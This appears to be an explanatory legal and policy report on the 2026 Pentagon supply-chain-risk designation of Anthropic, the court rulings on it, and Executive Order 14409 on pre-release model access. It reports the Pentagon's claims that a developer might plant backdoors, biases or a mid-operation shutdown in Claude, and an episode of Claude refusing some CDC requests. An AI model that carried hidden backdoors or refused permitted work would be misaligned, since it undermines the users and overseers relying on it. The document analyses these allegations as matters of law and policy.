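At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", barred military contractors from any commercial activity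 with it, and called the decision final. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

The Pentagon completed the paperwork the week after Friday, February 27. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and written, "I think we are very close here." The next evening he announced on X that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

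On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to stop using Anthropic's products and remove them within 180 days, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Lin dates the order to March 5. Claude was difficult to replace because until shortly before the dispute it had been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Bloomberg reported that the military was still using it in operations against Iran after the notice arrived. On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one for each statute Hegseth had used. Lin set aside one designation in August, and a federal appeals court upheld the other in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

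### How the two exclusion statutes work

Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Congress wrote it in 2010 out of concern that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack, for instance through malicious code hidden in components. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives the Pentagon and other agencies a similar power. Congress passed that act with foreign companies in mind, including the Russian security software maker Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE.

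| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the statute protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology more broadly, including software and services |
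| Who assesses the risk | The under secretary for intelligence, whose assessment other officials use to make a joint recommendation | The chief acquisition officer and the chief information officer, who make a joint recommendation |
| What the secretary must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
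| Supplier's chance to respond beforehand | None under the statute itself | Notice of the reasons and 30 days to reply, except in an emergency |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

The differences between the definitions matter for an AI developer. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy working in secret, which poorly describes a company arguing openly about a contract. FASCSA requires no adversary, and its term "manipulate" can describe a developer changing how its own product behaves. Anthropic argues that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only covert and hostile acts.

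Under Section 3252, the secretary must also notify committees of Congress and tell them which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the notices, but they contained no such discussion. He stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that anyone had examined them. According to Anthropic's brief, the Pentagon could have ended the contract for its own convenience, negotiated with its main contractors to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor, or declined to award it new work. It could also have begun debarment, the usual procedure for banning a contractor, which gives the company notice and a hearing.

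The risk assessment also came from the wrong office. Pentagon rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He told the court that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganization in 2025. That may explain why he wrote it, but nobody had amended the rule. A second official would have provided some check on a negotiator's frustration with the other side.

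Hegseth declared an emergency to skip the advance notice that FASCSA normally requires. The statute allows this when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and only to the extent that interest makes necessary. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic says there was no emergency, because the Pentagon had known about the restrictions for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The six-month period is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests, since it can be urgent to start replacing a system that takes months to remove. It is harder to explain why Hegseth could set a deadline on February 24 but could not give Anthropic his evidence of a supply-chain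 risk at the same time.

No American company had ever publicly received this label. Anthropic said so in a statement on February 27, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told Bloomberg that the step would be unprecedented. According to Anthropic's brief, the only publicly known earlier use of FASCSA was against a Swiss company with Russian backing. Earlier designations could have gone undisclosed, because Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about an exclusion.

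### What the posts claimed and what the designation ordered

Hegseth's post went well beyond either statute. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Google and Amazon each owned at least a tenth of Anthropic and also sold cloud services to the Pentagon, so the post, read literally, would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Venable compares the post to a ban on Huawei equipment that extended to contractors' non-federal work, but Congress had enacted that ban. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's boycott, but he did not withdraw it, and they would not agree to an injunction against it.

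Breaking Defense (2026) noted in March that the formal designation was narrower. The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic could not supply the department and that contractors could not use Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Within the Pentagon, though, the exclusion covered all of Anthropic's products, had no end date, and applied to subcontracts as well as direct purchases. The chief information officer's order covered all Pentagon systems, but Section 3252 applies only to national security systems, so excluding Anthropic from ordinary office software had to rest on FASCSA or on the Pentagon's normal freedom to stop using a product.

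Neither designation applied to civilian agencies. Under FASCSA, an interagency council can recommend orders that exclude a supplier from the whole government, but agencies acted on Trump's post instead. On February 27 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, told agencies that it was suspending Claude on its shared AI platform. State Department staff received instructions, based on the president's order, to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to use Claude. All three acted before any official had found in writing that Anthropic posed a risk.

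### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that it depends on whoever trains the model. Buyers can inspect most equipment before they use it, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can fully check it by reading the code. In his March 2 memo, Michael called Claude a black box, controlled by a hostile party, that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

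By then the government had shifted its emphasis from a sudden shutdown to future versions of Claude. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might quietly train its own moral and policy judgements into the next model, and that Pentagon testers might miss the change. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping a version it had already tested, but that version would soon be out of date. Hegseth wanted the newest models within a month of release, which meant the Pentagon would have to trust the company that made them.

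Michael also pointed to Anthropic's conduct. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, its leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. That would be a serious problem in an emergency. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record link the executive's questions to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and say the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir. Government lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

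Another argument concerns who should set the limits on military force. The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of a critical system keeping control over lawful military uses.

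These are good reasons for the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic, and the company never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. To justify the designation, the Pentagon also had to show why ending the contract was not enough. Its best argument is that other contractors' products also contained Claude, and cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove it from them. Government lawyers made this argument in court, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo.

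### Anthropic's answer and the disputed facts

Anthropic replied mainly that once the Pentagon has deployed a Claude model, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or turn it off. The model does not learn or drift while in use, and an update means replacing it with a newly trained one. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The usage policy is a contractual promise with no technical means of enforcement. The government produced no evidence against any of this and dropped the claim about a shutdown during an operation, which Michael had made in a sworn declaration on March 17. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only updates.

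The Pentagon has a better argument about updates. Anthropic acknowledges in its brief that it can influence a model before deployment, but answers that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version on realistic tasks, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests are inadequate, though good test results cannot rule out behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. That limitation applies to every developer's models. The government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than its competitors, but it treated Anthropic differently because it did not trust the company.

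Anthropic says this distrust has no basis. It points to its clearances and its years of work with the military, and argues that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly. This argument is persuasive against the charge of secret sabotage, but less so against the worry that a company with strong and public convictions might train them into its product. Accepting the "any lawful use" term would not have removed that worry either. The government told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of its contract, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the threat of designation if Anthropic signed.

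The two sides also disagreed about particular events. Michael described the December 4 discussion as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", while Lin read Michael's own account as describing an offer to make exceptions to the policy. Anthropic called the episode over the military operation a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. The record does not show what the executive asked, or whether the question concerned ethics, law or Claude's abilities. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which has stricter safeguards, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

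Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity and of becoming hostile in the press. Amodei had published a long essay and given a newspaper interview about AI in surveillance and weapons. But Hegseth had also criticized restricted models in public, and in their emails both negotiators complained about the coverage. The government later cited a memo in which Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". Amodei apologized for the memo's tone. The memo cannot have influenced the designation, because Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, the day before the press published the memo.

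## What the courts decided about the designation

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had used two statutes. Under FASCSA, it had 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). But the D.C. Circuit, as an appeals court, generally cannot be the first court to hear other federal claims. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic therefore needed a separate suit in a district court. It filed that suit in San Francisco, challenging the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company.

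The two courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March 2026 and ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. The D.C. Circuit in Washington left the FASCSA designation in force in April and upheld it 2–1 in September. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider ban on Anthropic has no legal force.

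### The interim rulings in March and April

On March 26 Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops the government from acting while a case continues. According to the legal publisher Chambers, she found that Anthropic would probably win, that without the order it would suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured the company. Fortune (2026) reported that she called the government's actions "broad punitive measures". Her order restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the posts and the designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier.

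On April 2, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. It did not ask that court for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation. On April 8 Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They acknowledged that it raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk and when the Pentagon may skip advance notice, NTD reported. But they decided that the concern about judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI in wartime outweighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk.

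The April order did not decide whether the designation was lawful. It also concerned a narrower set of measures than Lin's injunction, which also covered civilian agencies and contractors' private business. AEI attributed the different results partly to differences between the two statutes. Contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, even though a federal judge had blocked one of the two designations.

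### Why Lin found retaliation

According to Parloff, who covered the July hearing for Lawfare, both sides agreed that Lin could reach a final decision on the written record, without a trial. She issued her 59-page judgment on August 27. The US District Court for the Northern District of California applies a three-part test for retaliation under the First Amendment. A company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

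The government argued that the dispute was only about a contract term and involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had written and spoken publicly about how far governments should use AI in surveillance and weapons. She relied on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that negotiations between a government and a union can involve matters of great public concern. She also cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Court let the NRA pursue its claim that a New York official had punished its gun-rights advocacy by pressing insurers and banks to drop it.

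Lin found evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had increased partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had recorded no doubts about Anthropic's trustworthiness until the disagreement became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever contract it signed, which made it harder to say that the refusal alone had caused the designation.

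The timing is less clear than Lin suggests. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal. If the company had signed, it would probably have avoided the designation despite its statements to the press, which suggests that its refusal to sign prompted the designation. But that does not explain why a memo about technical risk cited press statements against the supplier. The motives were probably mixed, and it is hard to know whether the Pentagon would have gone as far without the public argument.

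The government also asked for the latitude that courts give it as an employer or customer. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher who criticized his school board, judges weigh an employee's speech against the government's interest in running its operations. Courts later extended this test to contractors. Lin held that the test did not apply because a customer can stop buying from a supplier but cannot forbid other companies to deal with it. She added that the government would lose even under this test, since its measures went far beyond the risk it described.

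At the July hearing, Lin asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no. Lin used that response to illustrate the danger of accepting a "purported lack of trust" as enough reason to act against a critic.

### Notice, the statute and the government's reasons

Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, due process protects a company's reputation only when the government both damages it and takes away a legal right or benefit. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a case about official notices that named people as excessive drinkers and barred the sale of alcohol to them. In Lin's view, Anthropic met the test because the government had labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

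The government must usually give notice and a chance to reply before making such a designation, unless it has an urgent reason not to. Lin found no urgency, because the Pentagon controlled when it installed new versions of Claude. The government also later filed its whole record publicly, so secrecy was not a reason to withhold it earlier. A chance to reply could have changed the assessment, because Anthropic could have explained why it had no technical way to disable Claude during an operation.

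Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert sabotage when it wrote Section 3252, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms. She accepted that courts should defer heavily to the Pentagon's predictions about security, but she found that the Pentagon had stated no basis for predicting that Anthropic would sabotage anything, so she had nothing to defer to. The Pentagon had also failed to discuss less intrusive measures, and its risk assessment came from the wrong office. Lin did not excuse these errors, because either safeguard might have changed the decision.

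Lin also concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the record. In this case, Hegseth had announced the outcome on a Friday, and Michael finished the justification the following Monday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), which allows officials to start with a preferred result, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the issue. The Pentagon's record contained a contractor's report dated February 26, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the government later described.

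The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help after calling it a risk. Michael's March 4 email about a nearly finished deal was the first example. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model, and the White House budget office was preparing procedures for other agencies. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable danger.

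One possible explanation is that officials distrust a supplier in battlefield systems but still want its help finding software flaws. Yet Michael's memo warned of hidden biases and backdoors, which would also be a serious danger inside an intelligence agency. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is particularly hard to reconcile with the memo because the agency is part of the Pentagon.

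Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's boycott, and ruled that a permanent injunction against the agencies was appropriate. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing, and breaking a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation. She also ruled against Anthropic on some claims about agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. The Pentagon could still lawfully choose another supplier, as MeriTalk noted.

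### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation

After Lin's judgment, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had no jurisdiction over the FASCSA designation. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the D.C. Circuit the same thing in early September, calling the designations "distinct agency actions".

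The three judges had disagreed at oral argument on May 19. Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. On September 25, Katsas wrote the majority opinion in No. 26-1049, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented.

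The decision depended mostly on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to interfere with its use. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only people with hostile intentions. The majority instead used a dictionary definition of "manipulate", "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny", which also appears in the statute, as declining to grant or allow something. Neither definition requires a bad motive. The question was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic and criticizes the ruling.

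Applying that definition, the majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited the dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Stanciuc quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. The definition helps explain why the two courts treated the same history so differently. Lin saw the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an innocent problem, but under the majority's reading, even a well-meant refusal could count as a risk if it denied the government a use it wanted.

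The wording of FASCSA gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list, and used "any person" where Section 3252 refers to an "adversary". Henderson answered that the other words in the list and the history of the law show Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Her reading makes better sense of the list, because Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage if "manipulate" covers any skilled control of a product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

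The majority said that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security assessments. Judges are supposed to interpret a statute for themselves, so this deference matters mainly when they review whether the facts show a risk. Katsas and Rao concluded that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance competing dangers. But their definition had already made the Pentagon's task much easier because it did not require malice. The government had to show only that Anthropic might restrict how the military used Claude, and Anthropic had openly said that it wanted to.

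The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. According to Stanciuc, it found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. That distinction does not fully address Lin's finding, because she had relied mainly on Anthropic's public statements about the contract dispute, and Michael's memo expressly listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust.

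On due process, Katsas and Rao found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion, though the company got to object only after the exclusion had taken effect. Five weeks before the September ruling, in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, the D.C. Circuit had required notice before the Pentagon labelled a business a "Chinese military company", because officials had shown no particular need for haste. Anthropic could reasonably ask why a domestic supplier with Top Secret clearance should receive less protection. Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of FASCSA and did not address this question or the retaliation claim.

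### What a contractor may do with Claude

A hypothetical software company that uses Claude on four projects illustrates the practical effect. One project is part of a military command system, another tracks office supplies for the Pentagon, a third processes forms for the Treasury, and the fourth schedules flights for an airline.

| Project | Lin's August judgment | D.C. Circuit's September decision | Current position |
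|---|---|---|---|
| Military command system | Removes the Section 3252 exclusion | Upholds the FASCSA exclusion | The company may not use Claude |
| Pentagon office supplies | Removes Hegseth's boycott; Section 3252 does not cover ordinary office systems | Upholds the FASCSA exclusion | The company may not use Claude |
| Treasury forms | Bars the Treasury from enforcing Trump's order | Does not apply | The company may use Claude unless the Treasury lawfully chooses another product |
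| Airline schedules | Removes Hegseth's boycott | Does not apply | The company may use Claude |

The boundary is less clear when projects share code. Suppose the company used Claude to write a scheduling component for the airline and later wanted to reuse the component in the Pentagon's supply software. The component might not contain Claude or need it to run, but Claude would have helped produce it. Trade associations told Lin that contractors had no clear guidance on products that included work done with Anthropic's help. A cautious company might keep separate teams and code for military work. Or it might stop using Claude altogether, which would give the government part of the boycott that its lawyers conceded no statute authorized.

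The two orders are compatible because the Pentagon can obey both. Lin prohibited the government from using Section 3252 and the February posts against Anthropic, but did not order it to buy Claude. The D.C. Circuit allowed an exclusion under FASCSA, but did not approve a ban on private business with Anthropic or on purchases by civilian agencies. The statutes are also worded differently, so a company could in principle be a supply-chain risk under FASCSA but not under Section 3252.

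The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both determinations on March 3 after the same dispute, yet Lin found unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found a legitimate disagreement over a contract. Part of the difference may be that Lin considered the designation together with Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's boycott, which looked much more like punishment than a decision to stop using a product. Still, it would be odd if Hegseth had a different motive for each determination. The D.C. Circuit cannot overrule a judge in California, and its reasoning does not bind the Ninth Circuit, so only the Supreme Court could resolve the conflict for both circuits.

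### Does the ruling cover every supplier with usage limits?

All the leading AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they publish acceptable-use policies. Under the majority's definitions, training a model to refuse is a way to "control" it, and a refusal can "deny" the customer a use. Henderson warned that a contractor able and willing to enforce such limits would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation whenever the Pentagon thought the limits unreasonable. An ordinary licence that caps a program's number of users could fit the definition too. CCIA fears that the government could use the law to coerce suppliers during negotiations.

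The objection is right about the definition, but meeting it is not enough for an exclusion. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Those findings would be difficult to justify for a cap on users. The majority also relied on actual refusals and an actual dispute over a military operation. Most suppliers with usage limits would therefore be safe from exclusion if officials take these conditions seriously and courts check that they do.

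That is a large assumption. Lin found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures, yet the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion that required the same finding. If judges accept such findings without much explanation, the breadth of "manipulate" matters more, because a supplier's main protection is then the secretary's own judgement.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a buyer may choose what it relies on. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court recognized the government's broad freedom to decide whom it buys from and on what terms. Thayer argues that the military must be able to demand certain assurances from the developer of an AI system that missions depend on. A commander planning an operation needs to know whether the software will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment could be dangerous whatever the developer's reasons.

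That justifies keeping Claude out of military systems, including as part of other companies' products. But the Pentagon could do this with a contract clause, although changing many existing agreements might be slow. Anthropic's other customers also learn from the designation that the government considers the company dangerous. A developer that accepts the "any lawful use" term has little reason to expect that label, so the threat is mainly to developers that refuse.

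### The litigation in late 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that he skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's judgment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that American businesses risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

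The full D.C. Circuit rarely rehears cases, but Anthropic's chances may be better than usual. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) identifies three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Morse predicted on November 20 that the court would probably rehear this case. Granting a rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude unless the court also suspended the designation.

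The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. No settlement or Ninth Circuit ruling on Lin's decisions is publicly known. As of early December 2026, the Section 3252 designation is void and the FASCSA designation remains in force.

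## Voluntary government access to models before release

In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, White House officials were considering how to give the government access to the most capable models before other users. Trump's advisers had written in the July 2025 Action Plan that release decisions were fundamentally a matter for developers, but a new Anthropic model gave the White House a reason to reconsider.

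### Mythos and the "FDA for AI"

Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, in April 2026. It is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes its cyber capabilities as unprecedented. Anthropic feared that hackers could use Mythos for devastating attacks on critical infrastructure, so it limited the release to selected organizations for defensive work.

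People have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so it matters who gets such a model first. Software makers who have it a few months before criminals do can repair many of the flaws it finds, but if everyone gets it on the same day, an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Anthropic alone decided who would get access first, and a competitor with a similar model could lawfully have sold it to anyone.

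On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create a working group that could oversee testing of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called Mythos a "wakeup call" and took the plan as an admission that large technology companies cannot regulate themselves (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

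Both the timing and the order Trump eventually signed suggest that Mythos caused the change. He did not name the model in the order, but the only capability he told officials to measure was skill in cyberattacks. The Action Plan had also warned about biological and chemical weapons. If a general worry about dangerous AI had driven the new policy, the order would probably have covered those risks too.

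Some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. The comparison has some merit, since AI developers, like drug makers, know far more about their products than their customers do, and some harms are hard to undo. But the FDA judges a drug for particular uses, using evidence from clinical trials. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and scientists have not agreed on a trial that would show it to be safe. Congress also gave the FDA its power, and it has given no agency similar power over AI.

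### The cancelled signing on May 21

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday, May 21. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14 days. The White House called off the signing hours before the ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it."

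Press accounts name three main opponents. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March, called the president that Thursday to express his concerns. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly made similar calls. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes their success to allies inside the government who wanted AI to advance faster, including officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. One of Semafor's sources said OpenAI supported the order.

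A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". The source also called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive term for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. These accounts rely on unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to take credit for stopping the order or blame someone else for it. The accounts are compatible, though, because a president who already disliked regulation would have been easier for the callers to persuade.

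Musk and Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because their companies develop advanced models and a 90-day wait could be costly in a fast-moving market. OpenAI would have faced the same wait but still backed the order. It may have thought the security benefit was worth the delay, or preferred a light federal scheme to whatever might come later.

### What the delay changed

Trump signed the order on June 2, without a ceremony. It is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. BGR found two notable differences.

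| | May draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Outside the group that officials must consult | Consulted through its standards institute |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The shorter window is the more important change. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software commonly give the maker 90 days to repair it before publishing the details, as Google's Project Zero team has long done. The draft would have given the government about the same amount of time. In 30 days, officials can test a model and warn the makers of the most exposed software, but many repairs will take longer. The period in which only trusted partners have the model could provide more time, though the order doesn't specify its length.

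Before the signing collapsed, companies were already asking for 14 days, so it is hard to say how far the phone calls caused the cut. The opponents did not win the ban on licensing, because it was already in the draft they objected to. They may have worried less about the text than about what a later administration could build on it.

The second change gave the Commerce Department a purely advisory role through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and houses CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI had the government's most direct experience of testing models before release. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order the administration's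 first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. That is true of presidential orders, but the government had been doing such evaluations for almost two years.

### How the June order works

Trump gave most of the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and services such as power and water. The deadlines below are calculated from the time periods in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

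| Task | Who leads it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2, 2026 |
| Prioritize the cyber defence of the Pentagon's own systems | Defense secretary | July 2 |
| Issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | July 2 |
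| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | White House budget office | July 2 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Develop the classified benchmark and the access framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |

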